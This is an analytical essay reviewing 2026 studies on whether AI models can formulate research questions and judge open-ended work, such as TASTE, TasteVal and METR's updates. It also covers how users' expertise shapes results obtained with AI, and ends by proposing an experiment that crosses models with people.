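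*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) extends the approach beyond programming. A model reads a passage and writes a problem about it. One of the prompts requires the problem to be unambiguous, assessable and accompanied by a reference answer. This requirement makes sense for training, but it excludes questions whose criteria for success are still unsettled.

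Research needs questions that nobody has answered, and in pure mathematics an AI agent has formulated some of its own. In *PatternMiner*, Zeng, Hasan and colleagues (2026) gave the agent five broad problems from a well-known survey by Richard Stanley. The agent computes many examples, trains a small model to predict some property of them, and inspects what that model relies on. It then turns the pattern it finds into a conjecture and searches for counterexamples. When it finds one, it can revise the conjecture or move to another question, and the logs contain 17 such shifts. The work led to new theorems on four of the five problems.

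In one of the problems, the agent's goal was to find out when certain whole numbers that count geometric configurations are zero. Its computations suggested an inequality, and the proof of that inequality settled two conjectures that other mathematicians had published. Settling them is better evidence of the inequality's value than the researchers' own opinion would be, although that value came from questions other people had asked.

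A second result on the same problem needed human help. Mathematicians can sometimes show that one of these numbers is zero with a test that keeps only some dimensions of the geometry. The agent looked for zeros that the test would miss unless it kept five dimensions, then six, then seven, but didn't move on to the general question. Zeng and colleagues directed it to look for a construction that works at every size. This led to a proof that no fixed number of dimensions is enough for the test to catch every zero.

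PatternMiner fits Tian and Narayanan's definition of F-1. People supplied the broad problems and the agent formed its own conjectures, but at one decisive point a person asked the better question. It is uncertain whether the elaborate procedure improved the agent's choice of questions. Models without it tended to find formulas for special cases, but they had only 15 minutes per problem.

Zeng and colleagues expect good conjectures to become scarce as proofs become plentiful. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) addresses this need by making taste in problems an explicit target, and combines search with a check of each conjecture's meaning and form. But as with research proposals, passing these checks does not show that a conjecture is worth years of work.

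### What would count as originating a question

Neither the information-theory survey nor PatternMiner offers an F-2 question that independent experts found worthwhile. Few tests check for one. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (Jing, 2026) makes this point about a benchmark that grades long research reports against criteria from experts' survey articles. The benchmark measures whether a system can find the evidence and draw the expected inferences, but not whether it can redefine the question. A report arguing that the question was misconceived might well be right and still score badly.

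If a model proposed a good question and a person decided to pursue it, that decision alone would not mean that a human had formulated the question. Similarly, a doctoral student can have thought of a project even though supervisors and funders decide whether it goes ahead.

However, most of the credit for a good question can belong to whoever selects it. If a model writes 1,000 questions whose quality follows a bell curve and a perfect judge picks the best, that question will be about 3.2 standard deviations better than the model's average, and all of that advantage comes from the judge. If the model had ranked that question first before anyone commented, the credit would belong to the model. Tian and Narayanan's definition of F-2 partly accounts for this by requiring the system to explain the question's importance before people select it.

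It would be unreasonable to require that people contribute nothing. Human researchers also inherit a field, its literature and most of its concepts, and very few introduce a concept as important as Galois's groups. A standard that excluded every model because it learned from human writing would also exclude nearly all scientists.

A model could meet a fair standard for formulating problems and still have little effect on research, because people might not see the point of its best questions. A laboratory could let the model pursue those questions anyway, so human selection is a policy the laboratory can change. If the laboratory prefers to choose the questions itself, it has to judge their value before anyone knows the answers, and the limit then comes from how well it can evaluate them.

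## How well models judge work that cannot be checked

A laboratory that doubts its own choice of research questions could let a model choose them, if the model judges research at least as well as its staff do. In tests from the second half of 2026, most models did no better than chance at picking the better of two research proposals, but the best model did better than experts at deciding which experiment to run next.

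### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals is better. The study began with 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. The final set had 45 questions with three proposals each.

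Ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, rated the proposals. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To test whether these preferences were more than one person's opinion, Baig and colleagues compared each rater's preferences with those of the two raters in the other pair, who had not joined that discussion.

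| Rater's confidence | Agreement with the other pair before discussion | Agreement with the other pair after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Agreement was 53%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. It rose clearly above chance only when Baig and colleagues combined discussion with a filter for strong confidence, which kept fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. Discussion alone did not help, perhaps because it drew the two people in a pair together without bringing them closer to the other pair.

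For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one rater had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs. That left 92 pairs. Scores from raters outside the conversation favoured the same proposal 77% of the time, which is the study's estimate of expert accuracy on clear cases. Two researchers judging an ordinary pair of these proposals agreed about as often as they would by chance.

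The 19 models scored between about 41% and 60%. Guessing on 92 pairs would give a score within ten points of 50% about 95% of the time. Only Claude Fable 5, the top scorer, exceeded that range. It got about 55 pairs right, nine more than expected from guessing. If all 19 models guessed independently, at least one would do this well about 40% of the time, so the score alone is weak evidence of skill.

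Better evidence is that Fable 5 improved when it reasoned for longer, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats. Leike had guessed that reasoning doesn't help on the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic has correct labels, but Fable 5 looks like an exception.

The newest models in the study were released in the summer of 2026. One of them, Claude Opus 5, did no better than chance, so scores did not rise steadily with release date. However, a test with 92 pairs could easily miss a rise of several points. Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September, too late to be included.

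### Why the models did badly

The probabilities some models gave shifted by up to 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, but the models that shifted most also tended to score worst.

Models also favoured proposals that answered the given question. The raters' instructions, which the models also saw, were not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, because good research may address a different one. When both proposals came from the same question, the models' written justifications still relied on this criterion 42% of the time, compared with 5% when the proposals came from different questions. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on 18 pairs of this kind.

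That gain amounts to about three pairs and would add about three percentage points across all 92, so the bias explains little of the gap between the best model and the researchers. It could matter more in practice, where the person asking for a judgment nearly always supplies the question. A laboratory that asked a poor question might get the proposal that best fits it, even if another available proposal would have led to better results.

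Examples of the raters' preferences helped some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Opus 5. The justifications suggest this is because models with examples often checked which techniques a particular researcher tended to like and applied those preferences as a rule, without learning what made the proposals good.

The way Baig and colleagues produced the proposals may also have lowered the models' scores. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 initial candidates for each question and graded candidates over several rounds of selection. Before any rater saw the proposals, this selection had probably removed many of the differences in quality that a model can detect. If half the candidates had a flaw obvious to both people and models, for example, the selection would remove them and leave pairs that differ mostly in ways models find hard to detect. A model could therefore be quite useful for sorting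 unfiltered proposals and still score near 50% on this test.

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that people beat chance only after talking to one another, and that the models had no opportunity to do so. The reply conceded both points but defended varying the models' reasoning effort as a more principled way to compare them at a given amount of computation.

In 17% of the disagreements in the discussion transcripts, one rater had misread the proposal, and in 9% one rater did not know of relevant earlier work. A model that reads carefully and knows the literature might need less help with those. In another 23% the raters had different expectations, for example about how widely a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. An experiment could settle how widely a technique works but not how much novelty is worth, so on some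 pairs a model may fail to match the label without having made a mistake.

### Choosing experiments with an automatic score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a different part of research judgment. Each model received a fixed problem and had to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. It described the experiments in words, and a separate agent, always based on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on a single AI chip. The eight tasks included selecting data for training a language model and predicting human preferences.

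Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who worked under the same conditions and with the same coding agent. They compared models with the best human attempt on each task. If that attempt took 40 hours of computing time to reach a score and a model took 20, the model was twice as efficient. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the experts' efficiency, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, while the experts' attempts cost $9,123, most of which was salary.

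Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to be easy to verify, and by the standards of research they were very easy, both for the evaluators and for the model while it worked. A script scored every submission on test data that the model never saw, so nobody's opinion of an experiment affected the result. The model also received a score on similar data after each submission and could use it to decide what to try next. Scoring usually took under ten minutes.

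The contrast with TASTE is not explained by newer models, because Opus 5 was tested on both. It did not beat chance on the proposals, but it was 1.12 times as efficient as the experts on four of the experimental tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the score on the same four tasks, telling the models that a hidden measure existed but not how it worked. Opus 5's efficiency fell to 0.54 times the experts', and that of the much weaker Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

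Losing the score roughly halved efficiency, though with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models because the experts whose attempts set the standard still had their score. Without it, both models built their own tests. Opus 5 often looked for public datasets similar to what it expected the hidden data to be. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a held-out part of its training data, where results often predicted the hidden score poorly. This suggests that models can get better at choosing a good measure of success.

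If the halving is real, automatic scoring explains much of the difference between the two studies, but probably not all of it. An experimenter who chooses badly can see the result within a few hours and try something else, whereas the models in TASTE had to judge months of work that nobody had begun. TasteVal also does not measure the ability to pick a problem worth solving, which is a different skill from working on a problem that somebody else has picked.

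The experts were still better at some kinds of judgment. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, a strong model from the same family as Fable 5, rarely repeated an experiment, so it had less evidence of whether an improvement was real or due to luck.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked for originality by having another model search the literature and classify 540 of the final submissions. It found none with an entirely new structural component. Most either followed a known recipe or combined known parts. None of the experts' final submissions contained a new component either, so the result does not show that only people can contribute one.

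### Research without a ready-made score

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is best known for estimating the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long people need for them. It updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did.

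Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, when models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These findings conflict if the bar is usefulness, but both could be true if the bar is lower and a competent design can meet it even if METR wouldn't want to run it.

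The rise in ratings over the year matters more to the hypothesis than their exact level, because they should not have risen if models' judgment had already reached a fixed limit a year earlier. But METR's researchers were also the judges, so they would have given an excellent evaluation a poor score if they missed its point.

The same may be true of the philosophical arguments. In September, METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset, which uses experts' ratings because there is no independent answer key. If the November task worked the same way, a model that scored below people was worse at predicting experts' ratings, but not necessarily worse at philosophy.

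Models can also judge badly while doing research themselves. When METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. The model was apparently better at pursuing a goal than at choosing one, since it had also solved some difficult software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests.

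A test from Epoch AI complicates the idea that automatic scoring makes the difference. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which agents try to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper that they have never seen. The first comparison was with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and their best efforts achieved 15% of that technique's performance gains.

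Performance gains are measurable, so a missing verifier can't easily explain this result. The agents lacked a good idea about where to look. Together with the absence of new components in TasteVal, this suggests that a reliable score helps models improve on known approaches much more than it helps them find new ones.

However, the comparison is demanding. Owen and Bye used a single human technique that had worked well enough to publish. Many researchers presumably pursued other ideas in the same period without success. An agent that recovers 15% of a successful paper's gains may therefore be closer to the typical researcher than it appears.

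Companies' own records cover more ordinary work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's models did worse on such tasks than on METR's original tasks, which were easier and more verifiable.

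Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time with the length expected from benchmark results. The expected length was 33 times the actual length in OpenAI's data and 41 times in Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a model expected to succeed 80% of the time on 33-hour tasks would do so only on one-hour tasks.

Some of that gap may come from weak judgment on tasks without a clear check. But staff also leave out background they take for granted, and real systems are messier than benchmark tasks. In OpenAI's breakdown, success does not closely track how easily the work can be checked. Success was lowest on code that serves models, though programs can test much of it, and highest on monitoring training runs, which involves deciding whether something odd is worth worrying about.

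Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best experts in TasteVal, but according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". Success on one well-defined part of research judgment evidently does not mean that a model can take over the rest.

### What agreement with experts can measure

In TASTE, a correct answer is one that a researcher prefers. Whether such a test can reveal better judgment than the researchers' own depends on how the researchers' errors relate to one another.

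Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each researcher finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so 77% agreement means

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77

which gives p ≈ 0.87. A judge who was always right would match a researcher's label whenever the researcher was right, and would therefore score 87%. On these assumptions a model that scored above 77% would be a better judge than a single researcher.

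Suppose instead that all the researchers make the same mistake on 20% of pairs and are right about the rest. They agree every time, so their estimated accuracy is 100%. A judge who was always right would score 80% and look worse than any of them. We cannot distinguish these situations from the agreement figures alone, and researchers who read the same papers and work in the same programmes probably share some mistakes.

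A model could also beat individual researchers on such a test by learning what researchers typically think, including their shared mistakes. Something close to this happened with food in *TasteBench* (2026), where a model predicted which of two products a panel of consumers would rate higher on average. The model was right 66.1% of the time, while the median panelist, compared with the rest of the panel on the same pairs, was right 65.0% of the time. Individual panelists agreed so little that the human standard for predicting their average was low, and the panel's ratings were unreliable enough to limit the best possible score to about 82.5%.

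A food company wants to know what the panel likes on average, so the model with the higher score is the better judge. But when a laboratory chooses a research proposal, it wants to know whether the work will turn out to be valuable. Researchers' average opinion is evidence about that, but a model that predicted this opinion perfectly would also reproduce every error in it.

A model can score well on a test of judgment without judging the work. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, examined their own pilot test, for which three experts had compared 250 pairs of items. A program that always chose the first item would have scored 95.6%, because the preferred item came first in that share of pairs. A program that used only a cue in the filenames would have scored 91.2%. Even after Wu and colleagues shuffled the order, all five models got every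 pair in the craft categories right, because the choices were too easy. Always choosing the first proposal would not have helped a model in TASTE, because its scoring gave both orders equal weight.

### What poor judgment implies

A laboratory has good reason to keep its researchers if a model judges worse than they do. If the labels in TASTE are right and the difference in value between the two proposals is the same in every pair, Fable 5, which is right 60% of the time, achieves 20% of the gain that perfect choices would bring over random ones. Researchers, who are right 77% of the time, achieve 54%. On this rough estimate, a laboratory that replaced its researchers with Fable 5 would lose more than half of what their judgment adds.

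Here models depend on people, but they can still improve steadily as long as the judge does not systematically reject the best work. A low score also doesn't show that models will keep needing human judges. They might learn to judge proposals in a few years, or the remaining difficulty might be disagreements that have no right answer.

The scores also matter for the training version of the hypothesis. If developers replaced human raters with a model that barely beats chance, training would mostly pass on that model's biases, such as a preference for proposals that stick to the question.

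Tests that compare judgments with later results avoid some of these problems, since a model can score well for being right when the experts are wrong. In an older example, *MLRC-Bench*, agents proposed and carried out new methods for seven machine-learning competitions. The best agent closed 9.3% of the gap between a baseline and the top human entry, and a model judge's ratings of how innovative the methods were did not match how well they performed. Those ratings would have been a poor guide for a laboratory choosing which method to pursue.

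In a more recent test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked various models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their study, given a description of each experiment and the results of earlier ones in the same attempt. The baseline forecast was that each score would equal the previous one. They also repeated some experiments with different random starting points to estimate how much error no forecaster could avoid. By late 2026 models had closed about half the gap between the baseline and that minimum error, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030. These experiments took only hours and produced a numerical score, so predicting their results is very different from predicting whether a research direction will succeed. But because the forecasts were compared with actual results, a model that predicted them better than any expert would have received a higher score.

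## Whether results vary with the person using the model

As long as models judge open-ended work less reliably than researchers do, people will keep deciding what to ask for and which answers to use. The use version of the hypothesis predicts that people who are better at choosing what to ask and judging the answers will get better results from the same model. Recent studies give this some support, but the differences between users are often small, and in several trials the weakest performers gained the most from AI.

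### Why expertise is hard to isolate

Anthropic (2026) analysed a million conversations with Claude from one week in February. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow category of task, and about 4 points when the company also adjusted for model, country and type of use.

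The longer-term users may have learned to ask better questions. They may also have been more skilled from the start, and people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude and so be missing from the data, as Anthropic acknowledges. A category such as corporate financial analysis can also include easy and hard requests. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and it may have rated conversations more favorably when users wrote well. An earlier Anthropic report found that the education level of Claude's answers tends to match that of the user's request. Better requests may lead to better answers, or Claude may simply match how plainly the user writes.

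The effect of professional expertise is even harder to isolate. Experts choose different tasks, correct the output by hand, and often could have done well without AI. Suppose an expert's report scores 80 out of 100 with AI and a novice's scores 60. If they would have scored 70 and 30 without it, AI added 10 points for the expert and 30 for the novice. The remaining gap of 20 points might come entirely from paragraphs the expert wrote.

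Researchers can avoid part of this problem by giving everyone the same task and randomly deciding who gets AI. This shows how much AI helped each group, but not whether the experts asked better questions, chose better answers or did more of the work themselves.

A well-known 2024 paper by Toner-Rodgers cannot serve as evidence on whether results vary with the user, because MIT disavowed it in 2025, saying that it had no confidence in the data. The paper reported that the best materials scientists gained most from an AI tool because they were better at judging its suggestions.

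### The same task with the same agent

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues gave 20 professionals at a large technology company the same task and the same agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data did not record who had left, so the participants had to construct a substitute for that information.

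When left to itself, the agent made the serious mistake of building the substitute from the same information it then used for prediction. For example, an agent might label everyone with few meetings a likely leaver, then "predict" this label from the number of meetings. The resulting model predicts the label with about 90% accuracy or better but provides no information about who actually leaves.

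Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with this mistake. Two data science experts realised that their model was circular, and no novice did. On questions about their own work, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%. The experts' work also scored higher for validity (59% against 50%), but the novices' notebooks were 14.6% more complete on average.

A nine-point difference in validity across only 17 notebooks could easily be due to chance, and Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. Everyone used AI on the main task, so the study can't show how much of the experts' advantage came from working better with the agent and how much from already knowing data science.

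Results also depended on how people worked. One expert handed the whole job to three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Participants who understood their work well had notebooks that were 30.4% complete on average, compared with 76.1% for the rest. The company's original version of the task allowed several days, and the careful participants might well have finished in that time. People who trusted AI more were also more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but their results were no better.

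A second model would not have been a dependable safeguard. GPT-5.6 Terra drafted the study's grades and sometimes missed the circularity too, so the human graders had to correct its drafts.

### Poor questions and poor choices

An older field experiment in Kenya comes closer to separating formulation from evaluation. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 640 entrepreneurs a business assistant based on GPT-4. The published version found no clear average effect on revenues and profits. But the assistant lowered performance by nearly 10% among entrepreneurs who had been doing badly beforehand, and may have raised it by over 15% among those who had been doing well.

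The difference appeared to come from the advice that the two groups chose to follow, not from the questions they asked or the advice they received. This suggests that the groups differed in how well they judged advice rather than in how well they posed problems. But the researchers randomized access to the assistant, not the choice of advice, so there may be other explanations. For example, the owner of a struggling business may recognise the best suggestion but be unable to afford it. A newer model might also give less bad advice, so choosing badly would do less harm.

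Poor choices also seem to have caused problems in an experiment at IG, a British financial technology company. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) compared web analysts, who regularly write articles for the company's website, with marketing specialists and technology specialists. Participants outlined an article and then wrote it, and the researchers randomly chose who could use the company's AI tools.

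In the Fortune article *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, Candelon and Bojinov (2026), two members of the research circle behind such experiments, describe results for web analysts, marketing specialists and technology specialists. The web analysts wrote the best outlines when nobody had AI, but with AI the three groups' outlines were statistically indistinguishable. AI also brought the marketing specialists' finished articles up to the analysts' level, but the technology specialists' articles remained worse.

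In interviews, technology specialists described cutting material that they took for marketing spin. They also made articles too short to rank well in search engines and removed calls to action. They were rejecting good output, which can limit results in a way that merely failing to notice it does not. They might have done better by leaving the AI's drafts alone, though neither account includes scores for the unedited drafts.

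The experiment involved 78 employees, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI helps employees learn faster but hits an ‘expertise wall’*. An even split would put only 13 people in each combination of occupation and AI access, too few to establish that the outlines were equally good. The outlines also provide little evidence about formulation in the full sense, since the company had already decided it wanted a web article.

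Writing prompts may be easier to teach than evaluating answers. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) studied students doing data science homework and found that technical experience was the strongest predictor of success. Demonstrations and extra time helped the students write clearer prompts, but the students still found it hard to evaluate the answers.

### When AI helps weaker performers most

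Several experiments found that AI helped less skilled people more than highly skilled ones. A simple form of the use version predicts the opposite, because it assumes that AI multiplies the skill a person already has.

In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (2026), Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues followed 133 American patent lawyers for three months. They randomly gave 90 of them an AI writing tool from Google Labs, while the other 43 used standard legal tools. Patent attorneys who did not know which lawyers had used AI scored the drafts. The AI group's drafts scored 0.34 standard deviations higher after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90 (Nordqvist, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, 2026).

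Dolan (2026) reports in *Prior expertise may determine whether AI builds skills or substitutes for them* that lawyers with less than seven years of experience seemed to gain more from using AI than senior lawyers did, though the difference was not statistically significant. The improvement came mainly from fewer weak drafts, with little increase in excellent ones. Perhaps neither the lawyers nor the tool could produce more excellent work, or perhaps the graders did not recognise it.

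Earlier experiments with customer support agents, sales agents and professional writers also found that weaker performers gained more from AI. *Verified, not generated* (2026) argues that AI narrows gaps between users when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack or when its output is reliably good. In the customer support study, the assistant had learned from successful agents' conversations and passed their methods on to novices. The results therefore still depended on human skill, much of it from those successful agents.

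People sometimes need very little judgment to get good work from a model. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, most participants with ChatGPT submitted its text unchanged or edited it only slightly. If strong and weak writers both submit the model's text, their scores will converge. This is evidence against the fixed-level claim about use, because these participants got good work without doing much to assess it. However, the experiment used simple writing tasks that left participants little to formulate.

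The pattern changes when a model is unreliable and the user has to notice that it is. In the experiment by Harvard and BCG researchers, AI narrowed the differences between consultants on tasks within the model's capability. *Verified, not generated* recounts that consultants with AI were less likely than those without it to reach the right answer on a task beyond that capability.

*AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025) proposes that who benefits most from AI depends on the complexity of the task, and that AI widens the gap between experts and novices on tasks that need deep domain judgment. The patent trial doesn't fit this view, because drafting a patent takes years to learn, yet AI helped junior lawyers at least as much as senior ones. The model's reliability on a task may matter more than the task's complexity.

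Novices can improve greatly with a model's help and still fall short of experts. In a trial of 573 consultants, reported in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave some of them ChatGPT for data science problems that were outside their skills and that ChatGPT could not solve on its own. Those with ChatGPT scored higher than the control group on three tasks but did not match expert data scientists. When they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, there was no evidence that they had improved.

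The patent trial suggests that AI use may nevertheless improve the judgment of people who already have some. At the end of the trial, all participants corrected an AI-written draft full of errors without using AI. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a Korean account of the trial, reports that senior lawyers who had used the tool for three months outscored other senior lawyers by 0.45 standard deviations. Junior lawyers showed no average gain.

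Only 24 junior lawyers completed this task, 17 with AI and seven in the control group. With groups this small, the margin of error is roughly 0.9 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a gain as large as the senior lawyers'. If the difference between junior and senior lawyers is real, AI could narrow the gap in their finished work while widening the gap in their judgment. It would also mean that using the model can raise a supervision ceiling, because experienced users become better supervisors.

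### Whether better models close the gap

Few studies vary both the model and the user. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2023 experiment that did. The researchers analysed 1,893 people who each made at least ten attempts to reproduce a target image with either DALL-E 2 or the more capable DALL-E 3. A program scored how closely the images matched the target. Because the researchers set the target and averaged the scores over all attempts, participants did not have to choose a goal or pick their best result. The scores therefore mainly reflect how well participants wrote prompts.

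The researchers then ran each group's prompts on the other group's model. The table shows how much average similarity changed compared with the old prompts on the old model.

| Prompts written by users of | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 (not significant) | +0.0164 |

The full gain of 0.0164 is about 0.19 standard deviations. Using the better model with the old prompts produced 51% of that gain, and the rest came from people writing new prompts, which were 24% longer on average. This split is imprecise because the reported p-value for the prompting effect implies a range from about 0.001 to 0.015, so the new prompts may have contributed very little of the gain or nearly all of it.

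The new prompts hardly helped on the old model, which suggests that writing good prompts helped more with the better one. Yet the gap between strong and weak performers narrowed, because the better model itself helped weaker performers more, while the benefit of writing new prompts did not clearly vary with skill. If the paper's performance scale runs from 0 to 100, as the average gain suggests, the estimates imply that the gain from DALL-E 3 was about 0.022 for the weakest performers and about 0.011 for the strongest. In a third group, GPT-4 automatically rewrote people's prompts, which removed 58% of the gain. It often added details that did not belong in the target image or subtly changed what the user had asked for.

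Jahani and colleagues also offer a simple theory of why the gap narrows. Quality depends on the model's capacity θ, the user's skill s and the effort x that the user puts in:

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

If each unit of effort costs k, the user does best to stop at a quality of

Q* = 1 − k / (θs)

If k is 0.1, users with skills of 0.5 and 1 reach 0.50 and 0.75 with a model of capacity 0.4. With a model of capacity 0.8, they reach 0.75 and 0.875, so the gap between them halves.

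The formula produces this result because it caps quality at 1, since a copy of an image can't be better than exact. If quality were θ × s with no cap, doubling the model's capacity would double the gap. A research proposal has no such maximum quality, so an experiment on copying images cannot show how better models will change the gap on open-ended tasks.

Under Jahani and colleagues' formula, a better model makes more effort worthwhile only while θs is below about 2.7 times k, but they state the claim without this limit. In the example, the more skilled user's best level of effort falls from about 3.5 to 2.6 when the model improves. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in an experiment with professional illustrators. AI sped up their early progress but sharply reduced the return on further work, and many chose to save time and accept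 lower final quality. The gap between experts and novices could therefore narrow partly because experts put in less effort.

A similar calculation applies to evaluation. Suppose a model's answers are wrong 30% of the time, and an expert catches and fixes 80% of the errors while a novice catches and fixes 20%. The expert's final answers are wrong 6% of the time and the novice's 24%. If a better model is wrong only 10% of the time and both users catch the same share of errors, their error rates fall to 2% and 8%. The gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to 6, although the novice is still wrong four times as often.

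This assumes that the remaining errors are as easy to catch as before. If novices miss all of them and experts still catch 80%, the gap is 8 points. If the errors are so subtle that both groups miss them all, expertise no longer helps. People may also give better models harder tasks, where errors are more common. The gap could then stay as wide in everyday use while narrowing on every task researchers hold fixed.

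### When the model does better alone

A person using a model can also get worse results than the model achieves alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who used language models with the models working alone. On most of the benchmarks with results for both, the best model alone had the highest average score. On LAB-Bench, for example, models alone scored 0.605 and novices using models scored 0.422. The novices must have failed to draw out good answers or to use them.

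On Humanity's Last Exam, the novices scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211, so human involvement does not always lower results. The researchers could tell when the novices lowered the scores because all these tests have answer keys. Someone who asks a model for a research proposal usually can't tell whether their own involvement made it worse.

A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern across many kinds of task. On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) notes that most of the experiments used AI systems that were not generative.

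A reanalysis led by Julian Berger and Stefan Herzog at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development suggests that the people in these experiments had too little chance to learn. According to idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), participants were told whether their decisions had been right in only 10 of the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis. When participants received this feedback and the AI explained its recommendations, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone. Results were distinctly worse when the AI gave explanations but participants received no feedback. However, none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may be responsible.

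If people learn when to rely on a model through feedback, that is hard to learn from open-ended tasks. A shopkeeper who follows five suggestions from an AI and sees profits fall some months later may never discover which suggestion was bad. A laboratory that rejects a model's best proposal will probably never find out what that proposal would have achieved.

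## Experiments that would test the hypothesis

An experimenter can learn what a laboratory missed by scoring the proposals it rejected as well as the one it chose. To test the hypothesis, the experimenter would also have to vary both the model and the people in the same experiment, because the rival views disagree about who gains when the model improves.

### Crossing models with people

Suppose a foundation wants research proposals on a crop disease. One person writes the request, including the constraints and success criteria. A model writes 20 proposals, and a second person chooses one but may not edit it. A panel scores all 20 without knowing which model wrote them, who wrote the request or which proposal the second person chose.

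Half the requests go to an older model and half to a newer one. Plant scientists write half the requests, and people with no training in the field write the rest. The people who choose come from the same two groups, which makes eight combinations of model, writer and chooser.

If the same expert wrote the request and chose the proposal, nobody could tell which step had helped. The ban on editing keeps experts from raising the score with their own writing. A useful baseline would be to send the foundation's original one-line request straight to each model and pick a proposal at random. If novices score below that baseline, their involvement is making the results worse.

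The table shows what four views predict, using invented scores from 0 to 100. The novices and experts could be either the formulators or the evaluators.

| View | Novices, older → newer model | Experts, older → newer model | Experts' gain minus novices' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision ceiling | 50 → 50 | 60 → 75 | +15 |
| Dependence without a ceiling | 50 → 60 | 60 → 70 | 0 |
| Substitution for human skill | 50 → 70 | 60 → 70 | −10 |
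| Capability ceiling | 50 → 50 | 60 → 60 | 0 |

If there is a supervision ceiling, only the experts can make use of the newer model's improvement. If there is dependence but no ceiling, both groups gain equally and the experts stay ahead. If there is substitution, the newer model supplies what the novices lack. If there is a capability ceiling, neither group gains, even with the best elicitation. Average scores are a poor guide to whether a capability ceiling exists, and *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that tests of leading models should look for the best performance the models can reach.

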